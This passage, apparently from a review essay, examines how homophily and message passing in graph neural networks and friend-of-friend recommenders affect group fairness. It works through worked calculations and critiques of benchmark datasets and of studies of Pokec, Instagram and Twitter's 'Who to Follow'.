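Suppose we now replace each person's value with the average of ten neighbours' values. The neighbours are drawn independently, and each has an 80% chance of coming from the person's own group. The mean for A becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the mean for B becomes −0.6. Each neighbour's value has a variance of 4.64, of which 4 is noise and 0.64 comes from not knowing the neighbour's group. Averaging ten neighbours divides this variance by ten, so the standard deviation is about 0.68. Averaging brings the group means closer together but shrinks the noise by more, so the ratio of mean to noise rises from 0.5 to 0.88 and the same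 guessing rule is now right 81% of the time.

| Neighbours from own group | Group means | Noise | Ratio | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | ±0.2 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 61% |
| 70% | ±0.4 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 72% |
| 80% | ±0.6 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 81% |
| 90% | ±0.8 | 0.66 | 1.21 | 89% |

With ten neighbours, averaging strengthens the signal only if more than about 67% of them come from the person's own group. At 50% the signal vanishes. At 20% the signal is as strong as at 80%, but with the signs reversed, so group membership can also be inferred when people link mostly across groups. The number of neighbours matters too. With 80% from the same group, averaging three neighbours lowers the ratio slightly, to 0.48, while averaging four raises it to 0.56.

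This calculation leaves out two things. First, a model that combines the neighbours' average with the person's own value keeps the original 69% clue even when the neighbours are evenly mixed. Second, friends often share friends, so their values are not independent, and further rounds of averaging add less than the formula implies.

The stronger signal's effect on decisions depends on how the model uses it. If the proxy is unrelated to the label the model has to predict, training should give it little weight. If the model approves everyone with a positive value, averaging widens the gap in approval rates from 38 percentage points (69% in A and 31% in B) to 62 (81% and 19%). But the difference between the groups' mean scores falls from 2 to 1.2, so a researcher who compared scores would conclude that averaging had reduced bias. For classification, *FairProp* measures parity on the final yes-or-no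 predictions, as most of these experiments do.

### How much homophily it takes

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, derived a general condition of this kind. They call homophily in the sensitive attribute topology bias. Their theorem states that GCN-style averaging increases bias if

(factor by which the distance between group means shrinks)² × (number of nodes averaged) > 1,

where the number is that of whichever group averages over fewer nodes. In the example, 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, so bias increases. For ten neighbours the condition puts the threshold at about 66% from the same group. The calculation above gives a slightly higher figure because it also counts chance variation in how many neighbours come from each group.

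Jiang and colleagues say this corrects the common belief that any homophily makes representations more biased. Their theorem defines bias as an upper bound on how much the representations reveal about group membership, not as a gap in decisions. They therefore also simulated networks, typically with 10,000 nodes, and measured the parity gap. Averaging widened this gap more when homophily was stronger, edges were denser and the groups were closer in size.

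They also found a larger increase in larger networks. But they held edge density constant, so each node in a larger network had more neighbours. A social network that gains members without its users making more friends should not show this effect.

### Pokec users and basketball players

Dai and Wang tested the idea on observed ties. Two of their datasets, Pokec-z (67,797 users) and Pokec-n (66,569 users), are samples of 2012 data from the Slovak social network Pokec. The task was to predict a user's field of work, and the sensitive attribute was region. Their third dataset covers 403 NBA players and their relationships on Twitter. The task there was to predict whether a player earned more than the median salary, and the sensitive attribute was nationality (American or not).

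About 95% of Pokec edges join users from the same region, compared with the 54% and 59% expected in its two samples if edges were placed at random. In the NBA graph, 73% of edges join members of the same group, compared with 61% expected at random. By the reasoning above, group membership should be much easier to infer from the edges in Pokec than from those in the NBA graph.

Dai and Wang measured departures from statistical parity (the parity gap) and from equal opportunity (the opportunity gap), both in percentage points. On Pokec-z, the GCN was more accurate than the MLP (70.2% against 65.3%), but it had a larger parity gap (9.9 points against 3.8) and a larger opportunity gap (9.1 against 2.2). The results on Pokec-n were similar. On the NBA data, the GCN's opportunity gap was 17.8 points, compared with 6.1 for the MLP, while the parity gaps differed less (7.9 against 6.0).

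The NBA test set had about 200 players, of whom only about 53 were from overseas. Changing the prediction for one overseas player would move the parity gap by nearly two points, as much as the whole increase.

Another of their results suggests that message passing is only partly responsible for the extra bias. They gave an MLP, which does no message passing, a numerical summary of each person's position in the network as an input feature. Its parity gaps were 6.9 points on Pokec-z, 8.7 on Pokec-n and 10.9 on the NBA data. Much of the extra bias therefore comes from information in the edges, which a model can use with or without message passing.

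Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison, and so did *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the parity gap of the MLP, then that of the GCN, by year of publication.

| Dataset | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 3.8 → 9.9 | 1.6 → 3.3 | 2.8 → 4.8 |
| Pokec-n | 3.3 → 9.6 | 1.5 → 3.5 | 6.6 → 7.8 |
| NBA | 6.0 → 7.9 | 22.4 → 23.7 | 4.0 → 2.0 |

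The edges increased the gap in eight of the nine comparisons, so the direction of the effect on Pokec is fairly well established, but its size is not. The increase was no more than about two points in either repetition, and the MLP's gap on the NBA data ranges from 4 to 22 points even though the MLP uses no edges. Qian and colleagues conclude that Pokec-z and the NBA data contain too little bias from edges to be useful for comparing fairness methods.

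### Graphs made from tables

Researchers made three other standard datasets from ordinary tables by drawing an edge between people with similar records, so these graphs contain no observed ties. German has 1,000 clients of a German bank, linked by the similarity of their credit accounts, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Bail has 18,876 defendants, linked by criminal record and demographic characteristics, with race as the sensitive attribute. Credit has 30,000 credit card users, linked by how they spend and pay, with age as the sensitive attribute.

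Qian and colleagues object that such edges only repeat information already in the features. Their results support this. The GCN was about as accurate as the MLP on German (71.5% against 71.4%) and less accurate on Bail (84.5% against 88.1%) and Credit (73.6% against 76.9%). Its parity gap was also much larger on all three, so anyone who wanted accurate and fair predictions from these data would do better without the graph.

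*Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data* (2025) defends German and Credit on the grounds that their edges come from different features from those used for prediction. The paper infers that the edges are independent of unobserved influences on the prediction features. But different features can be correlated. Someone's payment record and credit limit, for instance, may both depend on income. The defence also doesn't address the main objection, which is that the edges don't improve accuracy.

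*Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a research plan, repeats the criticism and proposes to use the synthetic data generator of Qian and colleagues, but it also lists German and Credit as suitable data. *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) still uses all three similarity graphs. It describes the NBA edges as links between players with similar on-court statistics, whereas Dai and Wang collected theirs from Twitter. Either the two papers use different graphs under the same name, or one description is wrong.

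In some datasets, the sensitive attribute is doubtful. According to the survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025), studies of fair graph unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, often treat a paper's category as the sensitive attribute in citation networks such as Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. A model that favours papers on one topic may be inaccurate, but it does not discriminate against a group of people. Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, make a similar objection to datasets in which the attribute describes a node's position in the network. They also note that the published Pokec data include labels and sensitive attributes for only about 1% of users, which makes it hard to check results in detail.

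### Amplification or accuracy?

A larger gap than the MLP's does not by itself show amplification, because if the true labels differ between groups, a more accurate model will usually reproduce more of that difference. Qian and colleagues report how many people in each group have each label, so one can calculate the parity gap of perfect predictions. The table compares this gap with those of the two models. Qian and colleagues collected the Sport and Occupation datasets from Twitter, and Synthetic 1 and 2 are artificial.

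| Dataset | Edges | Gap in true labels | MLP | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Similarity | 7.5 | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| Bail | Similarity | 7.5 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Credit | Similarity | 5.6 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Sport | Twitter follows | 85.5 | 30.4 | 81.1 |
| Occupation | Twitter follows | 33.5 | 21.4 | 25.2 |
| Synthetic 1 | Generated | 0.7 | 1.8 | 11.0 |
| Synthetic 2 | Generated | 11.7 | 10.5 | 22.0 |

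The GCN amplified the difference in the labels on German, Credit and the two synthetic datasets. It reproduced the difference almost exactly on Bail and produced a smaller one on the two Twitter datasets. Homophily can hardly explain the Bail result, because 52% of edges there join defendants of the same race, compared with the 50% expected from random placement.

The Sport dataset shows how misleading the parity gap can be. The task is to predict whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball, and race is the sensitive attribute. Most of the basketball players in the data are Black and most of the baseball players are White, so accurate predictions produce a large parity gap. Adding the edges raised accuracy from 67% to 95% and the parity gap from 30 to 81 points, but lowered the opportunity gap from 9.0 to 3.5 points.

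As with the teachers and bankers, the racial homophily of the edges in Sport comes from the players' sport. Overall, 83% of edges join players of the same race. Among edges within a sport, the share is 86%, about what random mixing within each sport would produce.

Synthetic 1 is a clearer case of amplification because its two groups have almost the same mix of labels. Qian and colleagues gave the densest same-label ties to people with negative labels in the first group and to people with positive labels in the second. Averaging over neighbours helped these people most. The GCN was right for 95% of the people with negative labels in the first group but only 79% of those in the second, so the second group received many more false positives. Amplification here depends both on who has neighbours with the same label and on how often people link within their group.

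The synthetic data can't show how common this is, because Qian and colleagues designed their datasets on the principle that "graph structure should amplify the bias information". They also modified the German, Bail and Credit datasets. In German they removed 4,000 edges between clients with different labels and added 2,500 between clients with the same label, which raised the GCN's accuracy to 82%. This increase is expected, because they chose which edges to change using the same labels that the GCN predicts.

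Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) compared several models in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, and the GCN did not have an unusually large parity gap. Averaged over their real datasets, which include German, the gap was 8.6 points for the GCN, 8.5 for the MLP, 12.0 for the GAT and 11.5 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with no access to edges. The standard deviations were between about 10 and 19 points, so these averages do not establish any difference between the models. They may also hide amplification in some datasets and reductions in others.

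### Perfect fairness from useless predictions

Both gaps have another weakness. *FairGSE* (2025) points out that a model that predicts a positive outcome for everyone scores perfectly on both, because the rates are 100% in each group. On German, such a model would be 70% accurate, nearly matching the MLP and the GCN. On Credit, it would be about 78% accurate and beat both, provided the test set has the same mix of labels as the full data.

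Qian and colleagues found that one repair method had a parity gap and an opportunity gap of exactly zero on the NBA data, but its accuracy was 48% and it did not correctly identify any player with an above-median salary. The cause was the rule for deciding which stage of training to use. On the German dataset, three common rules gave the same method parity gaps of 2.6, 5.6 and 8.2 points. When a paper applies different rules to different methods, the differences it reports may therefore come from the rules rather than the methods.

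### Unusual neighbourhoods

An average for the whole graph can hide large differences between nodes. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness*, define fairness for each node's neighbourhood. A neighbourhood is exactly fair if every value of the sensitive attribute is equally common in it. Under a relaxed version, the node's own group must be as common as the most common other group. With two groups, both versions require an even split, which removes the signal in the averaging calculation.

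Chen and colleagues report that about 90% of neighbourhoods in Cora are maximally unfair, meaning that all neighbours share the same attribute. Cora's nodes are papers, so the attribute is presumably their topic. A node with only one neighbour counts as maximally unfair whatever that neighbour's attribute is.

Equal representation is hard to achieve when groups differ in size. Among 80 majority and 20 minority members, everyone could have evenly mixed friends only if each minority member had four times as many friends as each majority member. Chen and colleagues' claim that an unfair neighbourhood always produces an unfair representation is too strong. If a feature has the same distribution in both groups, averaging it over friends from one group reveals nothing about which group those friends belong to.

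Loveland and Koutra study variation in a different kind of local homophily, which they define as the share of a node's neighbours with the same class label, such as the same occupation, rather than the same sensitive attribute. A model that learns mostly from people whose friends share their occupation may do badly for people whose friends do not. If such people are more common in one group, that group will receive worse predictions.

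They tested this on three datasets of real social or platform data. The first task was to predict which of 11,758 workers on a crowdsourcing site were banned, with language as the sensitive attribute. The other two were to predict the majors of 7,016 students on Facebook and the jobs of 69,949 Pokec users, with gender as the sensitive attribute. For each dataset, they compared a test set that resembled the training data in local homophily with one that differed from it. They subtracted the MLP's parity gap from the gap of each of seven graph models.

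On average, the shift to unusual neighbourhoods raised this difference by 8.6 points for the crowdsourcing site and 13.6 for Pokec, but lowered it by 3.4 for Facebook. The paper's headline figure, a drop in fairness of up to 24%, is the largest change for any single model, in percentage points. On Pokec, the repair method that produced this figure had a parity gap 70 points smaller than the MLP's on the ordinary test set and 46 points smaller on the unusual one. The difference could also rise because the MLP's own gap shrank.

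The largest change for an ordinary graph model was almost as big. GraphSAGE processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours, and its gap on Pokec went from 15 points below the MLP's to 8 points above it. This is better evidence that edges can harm fairness for people in unusual neighbourhoods.

Loveland and Koutra also rewired the three networks to control local homophily. In networks where most people had neighbours with the same label as their own, the parity gap rose by 8.8 points on average, and by as much as 30, when models were tested on people who did not. In networks where most neighbours had different labels, the gap fell by 5.4 points on average when models were tested on the exceptions. In both cases the gap moved in the opposite direction for some models, and each experiment was run only three times.

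Loveland and Koutra's theorem explains these results less well than they suggest. It concerns a model trained on data in which group membership perfectly predicts the label, and compares two people with the same label from different groups. The gap between their scores is proportional to 1 + d(2h − 1), where d is the number of neighbours and h is the share with the same label. If d is 10 and h is 0.8 in the training data, the factor is 7 for a typical person, 1 for someone with evenly mixed neighbours and 0 at h = 0.45. Only at h = 0.1 does it reach −7, which is a gap of the original size in the opposite direction. According to the formula, then, the gap shrinks for most of the people Loveland and Koutra are concerned about, although they conclude that it grows as people's neighbourhoods depart further from the typical one.

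Loveland (2022) reports in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* that models built for networks in which unlike nodes connect improved group fairness in mixed neighbourhoods by up to 25%. This figure is again a maximum, but the result suggests that the harm depends on both the edges and how a model uses information from neighbouring nodes.

### A gap where the groups are identical

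Averaging over neighbours can also make groups appear to differ when they do not. Subramonian, Chang and Sun (2022), in *On the Discrimination Risk of Mean Aggregation Feature Imputation in Graphs*, study algorithms that fill in people's missing features from those of their neighbours. In their example, six job applicants all have five years of experience, but this figure is missing for the three disabled applicants. Edges join applicants with similar work histories, and only one edge joins a disabled applicant to a non-disabled one. The algorithm fills in 5 years for one disabled applicant and 4.33 for each of the other two.

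A plain average of fives would be 5, but the algorithm scales values by the number of edges, which causes the error. The two applicants with the lower figure have three edges each, counting a link from each node to itself, and the third has four, so the lower figure is 5 × √(3/4) = 4.33. Two of the non-disabled applicants also have three edges and would have received the same figure if their records had been missing. The disabled applicants lose out because only their data are incomplete.

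The GCN uses the same scaling. A node with fewer edges than its neighbours can therefore end up with smaller values, even if all the nodes have equal features. In the models of growing networks, homophily leaves a minority with fewer edges than the majority, and message passing can make this difference in contacts look like a difference between the people themselves.

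## Recommendation: benchmarks, simulations and platform data

A contact recommender, such as Facebook's "People You May Know" or Twitter's "Who to Follow", changes the graph it uses, unlike a model that predicts people's jobs from their friendships. Each suggestion that a user accepts adds an edge, and the site uses the enlarged graph to choose its next suggestions, so a small bias in the early suggestions could grow.

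### How a recommender scores missing links

Most recommenders look for candidates among the friends of a user's friends. The simplest score for two unlinked people is the number of friends they share. The Adamic–Adar index, a common refinement, gives more weight to shared friends who have few friends. A shared friend with three friends adds 0.91 to the score (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 3), while one with 100 friends adds only 0.22. Another method takes two random steps along the edges from the user and suggests the person it reaches. Graph neural networks usually score a pair by multiplying the two people's representations entry by entry and adding up the results (the inner product).

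These scores can reflect group membership even though they do not refer to it. Suppose that friendships among the ten people in groups A and B form independently, with the same densities as before (0.60 within A, 0.50 within B and 0.17 between them). Two unlinked people would then share this many friends on average:

| | Candidate from A | Candidate from B |
|---|---|---|
| User from A | 1.55 | 0.75 |
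| User from B | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Candidates from A score higher on average for users in both groups. For users from A, this follows directly from homophily. Users from B see the same pattern because A is larger and more densely linked, so one friend in A connects them to several more people there.

In the feedback loop, members of A gain edges as users accept these suggestions, then turn up more often as friends of friends in the next round. But people also make and drop contacts on their own, so the recommender may not be the cause of a widening gap. To find out, a researcher has to know which suggestions the site made, which ones users accepted and which ties users would have formed anyway.

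### Benchmarks with hidden edges

Researchers usually test link prediction on a fixed graph. They hide some edges, train a model on the rest and check how highly it ranks the hidden ones. Nobody receives a suggestion, so the test leaves out the feedback loop. Models also score better if they reproduce homophily. If 75% of edges fall within groups, about 75% of the hidden ones will too, and a model that suggests an even mix of within-group and cross-group edges will miss many of them.

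Marey and colleagues applied this test to an unusually wide range of generated graphs, modelled on three real networks: links between political blogs, grouped by political side, and Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorships, both grouped by gender. For each network, they combined 32 settings for the relative size of the groups with 32 for the strength of homophily, giving 1,024 graphs per random seed. They trained three standard models, including a GCN, on 80% of the edges and had each model recommend ten new contacts to every node.

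They also measured 14 structural features of each graph, such as assortativity and the gap in average degree, and trained a statistical model to predict the recommenders' fairness from these features. The model explained at least 90% of the variation in fairness scores in every case (R² ≥ 0.90). Assortativity alone gave 81% to 97% of that R².

These figures are less impressive than they look, because only two settings varied within each use case. Any features that reveal the group sizes and the strength of homophily will predict most other things about such a graph, including how fair a recommender is on it. Real networks differ in many more ways. The range of graphs also favours assortativity as a predictor. In the real Facebook network, assortativity by gender was only 0.06, while the generated friendship graphs reached about 0.5.

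Marey and colleagues then examined whether other structural gaps matter when assortativity is statistically held fixed. They ranked the graphs on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that assortativity predicts, and correlated what was left. Parity between within-group and between-group recommendations was still worse in graphs with larger gaps of other kinds, such as the concentration of well-connected nodes in one group and unequal flows of information. For equal opportunity, the direction of the effect varied with the model and the use case.

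The result supports the view that homophily is not the only factor, but much of the effect that remained after controlling for assortativity probably came from group size, the other setting they varied. Assortativity is also a poor control because, as Saxena and colleagues warn, unequal group sizes distort it. Two graphs with the same assortativity may differ in both group sizes and strength of homophily. Isolating the effect of well-connected nodes would require varying their distribution while keeping group sizes and the strength of homophily constant.

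### Why fairness methods work on some graphs and fail on others

*On Dyadic Fairness* (Li et al., 2021) made parity between within-group and between-group links an explicit goal for link prediction. Its method, FairAdj, adjusts the weights of existing edges. Marey and colleagues tested FairAdj and five other fairness-aware methods on 256 graphs per use case, because training all six on the full set would have taken too much computing. Fairness varied much more from graph to graph than accuracy did, and no method was best in all three use cases.

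In the blog graphs, each political side clusters around a few heavily linked blogs, and few edges cross between the sides. Methods that learn from random walks get stuck around these hubs and rarely find the hidden edges between the sides. Three of the six methods avoided this problem and improved both accuracy and parity. One of them, DeBayes, gives hubs less weight. Another, Mattos and colleagues' MORAL, trains a separate model on the edges between groups, so it learns from them even though they are rare.

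MORAL's approach was less useful in the co-authorship graphs, where the main problem was the long average distance between men and women in the network. It split the edges among separate models, so each had only part of the graph, and accuracy fell. FairAdj also lost accuracy there. Only DeBayes, which corrects for differences in degree without altering the graph, clearly improved fairness. In the friendship graphs, which had no dominant source of bias, the two fairest methods lost some accuracy.

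Marey and colleagues conclude that a method's success depends on whether it addresses the source of bias rather than on how strongly it intervenes. This is plausible. If members of one group are hard to reach because they have few contacts, reweighting their existing edges may achieve little. But the researchers proposed their explanations after seeing the results. A stricter test would remove one source of bias from a set of graphs and check whether the method designed to address it loses its advantage. The generated graphs were also undirected and had only two groups, so the findings may not carry over to sites where people can follow someone who doesn't follow them back, or to groups defined by both race and gender.

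### Popularity within a group

A recommender can satisfy dyadic parity and still favour some members of a group over others. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023), in *Networked Inequality*, proved that a standard GCN tends to do this. For two people in the same group, the expected score is approximately

score of i and j ≈ C × √(d_i × d_j),

where d is a person's number of contacts within the group and C is the same for every pair in it. The approximation works best when the groups are nearly separate and each group is well connected internally. It results from the GCN's scaling by both nodes' degrees, which also lowered the estimated experience of disabled applicants in the earlier example.

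Subramonian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network of researchers, grouped by discipline. Men in computer science have three collaborators in the field on average, and women have 1.25. At these averages, a man's score under the formula is √(3/1.25), or about 1.55, times a woman's, whoever is looking for a collaborator. Comparing recommendations within and between disciplines would not detect this gap, because both are computer scientists.

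The ratio can understate the effect on a ranked list. A user's degree is the same for every candidate on their list, so the formula ranks candidates only by the candidates' degrees. If the site shows only three names, all three may be men. In this limiting case, everyone in computer science would see roughly the same popular people, apart from those they already know.

Subramonian and colleagues found that a GCN may lack this bias if it scales contributions only by the receiving node's degree. Their proof concerns the scores for a given graph. Whether those scores make popular people even more popular depends on what users do with the suggestions.

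### Simulating repeated recommendations

Simulations can follow the feedback loop for many rounds, but researchers have to decide how users respond. *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021) starts from a sample of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and 2.8 million links between them. It changes some group labels and links to create networks with different minority sizes and levels of homophily.

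In each of 20 rounds, a random fifth of the users received three suggestions from among their friends of friends and accepted one on average. In one version of the simulation, users always accepted the first suggestion; in another, they accepted a random one; and in a third, they were more likely to accept higher-ranked suggestions. The simulation added about two million links, 71% of the original number. All of them came from the recommender, and no links disappeared.

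A minority that mostly linked to its own members received more than its share of suggestions, while one that mostly linked outside received less. The advantage grew fastest with a method based on random walks and one based on patterns in who follows whom, and was slight with the Adamic–Adar index. Changing the rule for accepting suggestions made little difference. However, none of the rules depended on group membership, so Fabbri and colleagues did not test how users who prefer their own group would affect the feedback loop.

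The advantage also went to very few people, so a group can gain visibility on average while most of its members gain almost none. In the network with a homophilic minority of 10%, the best-connected 1% of that minority received more than 75% of the minority's exposure after only five rounds.

*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) simulated more compliant users, who followed the top suggestion and dropped one existing link at random in each of 30 rounds. A user who began with 30 links, the average in these networks, would lose nearly two thirds of them. Each network had 1,000 people, 30% of them in the minority. The paper measured the minority's visibility as its share of the top 10% of people by PageRank. Three similar algorithms, including Twitter's, reduced that visibility when both groups were equally homophilic, but could increase it when the minority was more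 homophilic than the majority.

A simple calculation explains most of this pattern. It starts from a random user, follows two random links and records the group of the person reached. The table compares the minority's share of these friend-of-friend suggestions with its share of existing links. The calculation leaves out differences in popularity. Homophily is measured on the scale used in Karimi and colleagues' model, where 0.5 means no group preference.

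| Homophily (majority, minority) | Minority's share of existing links | Share of suggestions | Visibility in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 26% | 23% | Falls |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 35% | 38% | Can rise |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 63% | 63% | Little change |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 10% | 10% | Little change |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 47% | 38% | Falls |

The calculation also agrees with the results of Fabbri and colleagues. In their network with a homophilic minority of 10%, the majority was neutral, and the calculation gives the minority 16% of suggestions. For a minority of 30% that links mostly outside its own group, it gives 24%. The two studies do not conflict, because minority homophily helps the minority when the majority is neutral but hurts it when the majority is equally homophilic.

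The last row of the table needs a different interpretation from the first. Ferrara and colleagues count any fall in visibility as a loss for the minority. But when both groups prefer outsiders, the minority starts with far more than its 30% share of links, and friend-of-friend suggestions lead majority users back to their own group. The resulting fall may bring the minority closer to proportional representation.

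Node2Vec, which suggests people in similar positions in the network, was the only one of the five algorithms that made the distribution of followers more equal. But in networks where both groups were homophilic, it also increased the share of links within each group. A site that adopted it to help less popular users might therefore become more segregated.

Showing users longer lists would probably not help an under-represented minority much. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* examined a single round of rankings and made no assumptions about how users respond. If a minority was under-represented in the top 5%, it usually stayed under-represented until the list covered about 80% of the network.

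*Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) reports simulations in which friend-of-friend suggestions first reduced inequality in degree and later increased it substantially. The effects persisted after the recommender was switched off, partly because the links it had created influenced which ties people formed on their own. A platform that tested such a feature for only a few weeks could see inequality fall and miss the later increase.

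### Instagram before account suggestions

In *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks*, Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018) studied likes and comments among about 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of them women. They collected the data before Instagram introduced account suggestions. Stoica notes in later lecture slides that the graph contains only organic connections, which users made without a recommender. They then calculated which users the Adamic–Adar index and a two-step random walk would have suggested.

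Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, an article from Columbia University, gives the main figures. Women made up 48% of users with at least ten connections, but only 36% of those whom the Adamic–Adar index would have suggested at least ten times and 30% of those whom the random walk would have suggested that often. (The article words these figures as if they were percentages of all women.)

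This comparison exaggerates the recommenders' effect, because ten suggestions is a much more selective threshold than ten connections. A user apparently needed 320 connections to be in the top 0.1%, but only 23 suggestions from the Adamic–Adar index or 12 from the random walk. Users with ten suggestions from the random walk were therefore close to the top 0.1%, while those with ten connections were fairly ordinary. Women's share would probably have been lower in a more selective group even without a recommender.

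A fairer comparison is between the top 0.1% by connections and the top 0.1% by suggestions. Women made up 26% of the top group by suggestions under the Adamic–Adar index and 28% under the random walk. Their share of the top group by connections is less clear. Martineau reports that they outnumbered men by 54% to 46%, but Stoica (2020) states in *Inequality in graph algorithms* that most high-degree users were men. The size of the amplification depends on which account is right.

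Stoica and colleagues attribute the original imbalance to unequal homophily. Men were 1.2 times as likely to respond to men's photos as to women's, and women were 1.1 times as likely to respond to women's. If everyone started out equally active and popular, these preferences would give men 46.8% of all likes and comments, barely more than their 46% share of users. The preferences could have a much larger effect among the most popular users if popularity attracts more attention, but there could also be another cause. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a blog summary of the study, reports that the difference in homophily remained after controlling for how much people posted, but this does not rule out differences in what they posted.

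The study's theorem supports the idea that recommendations can amplify such an imbalance. In the model, newcomers either find contacts themselves or receive suggestions based on a two-step random walk, and they favour their own group as in the model of Avin and colleagues. Stoica and colleagues proved that, as the threshold for counting as best-connected rises, the minority's share of the users above it shrinks faster with recommendations than without them. The Morning Paper quotes them as saying that the algorithms "do not create bias ex nihilo".

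The theorem assumes a disadvantaged minority, but women were the majority on Instagram. Stoica's slides extend the result to groups with unequal homophily, which fits the Instagram data better. The theorem also assumes that users follow a fixed rule, and the Instagram analysis includes no accepted suggestions. Together they show who would have been recommended and how a gap could grow, but neither measures what Instagram's own recommender did.

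### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

The evidence from Twitter, by contrast, comes from a real recommender but includes no demographic groups. Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" to all users within about a week, starting on July 30, 2010. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after. New links rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day, an increase of about 22%. Twitter released no other major product at that time, and the increase remained after they controlled for growth in the number of users.

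The before-and-after comparison avoids a problem with counting clicks on suggestions. Some users who click would have followed the same person anyway, so clicks can overstate the recommender's effect. Others see a suggestion, ignore it and follow the person later, so clicks can also understate it.

Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers 50% faster after the launch. For accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers, the increase was roughly 15%. Su and colleagues trace this difference to three factors:

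- **The algorithm:** Friend-of-friend suggestions name people roughly in proportion to their number of followers. Su and colleagues proved this for random networks and confirmed it in Twitter's data.
- **Ordinary growth:** Without recommendations, an account with ten times as many followers attracts less than ten times as many new ones. The recommender therefore favours popular accounts more than users do on their own.
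- **Users' responses:** People were much more likely to accept a suggestion if it was for a popular account, perhaps because they recognised the name.

The third factor means that the algorithm was only partly responsible for the extra advantage of popular accounts, because users added to it when they chose among the suggestions. Records of the original suggestions no longer existed, so Su and colleagues studied users' responses with a week of data from October 2015. They consider it unlikely that using later data affects their qualitative findings, but it makes it harder to say how much each factor contributed in 2010.

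Other experiments suggest the effect is real. Su and colleagues describe a study by Daly and colleagues (2010) on IBM's internal social network, in which each group of about 600 employees saw suggestions from a different algorithm. The friend-of-friend algorithm gave popular users disproportionate gains there too. *Recommendation systems on social networks* (Su, 2018) reports a randomised experiment on "Who to Follow" that drastically changed individual users' networks.

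If a minority is scarce among popular accounts, as the growth models predict for many homophilic networks, Twitter's pattern would reduce the minority's share of attention. Suppose the minority makes up 20% of ordinary accounts but only 5% of very popular ones, and the popular accounts receive 30% of new followers before the launch. The minority then receives 15.5% of new followers. If popular accounts gain followers 50% faster after the launch and the rest 15% faster, the minority's share falls to 14.6%, even though it gains 18% more new followers than before.

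Whether that counts as harm depends on what followers are for. If people use the site to find information, members of the minority are better off with more contacts. If they compete for a limited number of jobs or speaking invitations that go to the most visible people, a falling share may leave them worse off.

### The objection that people want similar contacts

A recommender that suggests similar people may be giving users what they want. Shared interests and experiences are good reasons to connect. Twitter typically showed only three suggestions at a time, so each one added for diversity displaced another that the user might have preferred. If users kept ignoring these suggestions, adding them would make the feature less useful without integrating the network.

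The studies above provide little evidence on how strong this preference is. Fabbri and colleagues and Ferrara and colleagues assume that users ignore group membership, while Stoica and colleagues assume that users prefer their own group. On Twitter, Su and colleagues found a preference for popular accounts, which is not the same as a preference for similar ones. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier studies found more activity among users whose contacts came from several separate circles. But those studies were observational, and people in separate circles may still belong to the same demographic group.

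Even a strong preference would not make the suggestions fair, because they also affect people other than the user who receives them. A woman whom a site rarely suggests loses potential contacts because of other people's choices. She may never learn of this, and she cannot correct it by changing her own preferences. Her complaint is stronger when contacts lead to jobs. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* argues that because people depend on friends and family for information and opportunities, communities develop lasting differences in employment, income and health.

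People may also decline contacts from another group for reasons other than a preference for similar people. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which everyone needs one job opportunity. Some people receive several and pass the extra ones to their contacts. One privileged group receives more opportunities from outside the network, but nobody cares which group their contacts belong to.

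Suppose privileged people have a 20% chance of receiving no opportunity from outside and unprivileged people have a 60% chance. A privileged person passes an opportunity to a given contact 10% of the time, and an unprivileged person does so 2% of the time. The value of a first contact is the chance of receiving no opportunity from outside multiplied by the chance that the contact passes one on.

| Link between | Value to each person | Total |
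|---|---|---|
| Two privileged people | 0.020 and 0.020 | 0.040 |
| A privileged and an unprivileged person | 0.004 and 0.060 | 0.064 |
| Two unprivileged people | 0.012 and 0.012 | 0.024 |

If maintaining a link costs each person 0.010, people form links within each group, but privileged people refuse links with unprivileged people. The network becomes completely segregated even though nobody prefers their own group. A recommender trained on these choices would learn that privileged users decline links with unprivileged users and might stop suggesting them.

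Before costs, two links within groups are worth 0.064 in total, while two links across groups are worth 0.128. Links across groups are worth twice as much because they are less likely to bring an opportunity to someone who already has one. Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that when initial inequality is large enough, recommending more links between groups increases total welfare and reduces inequality. They assume that a recommendation removes the cost of connecting, so a privileged user in the example would accept an unprivileged contact even for a gain of 0.004.

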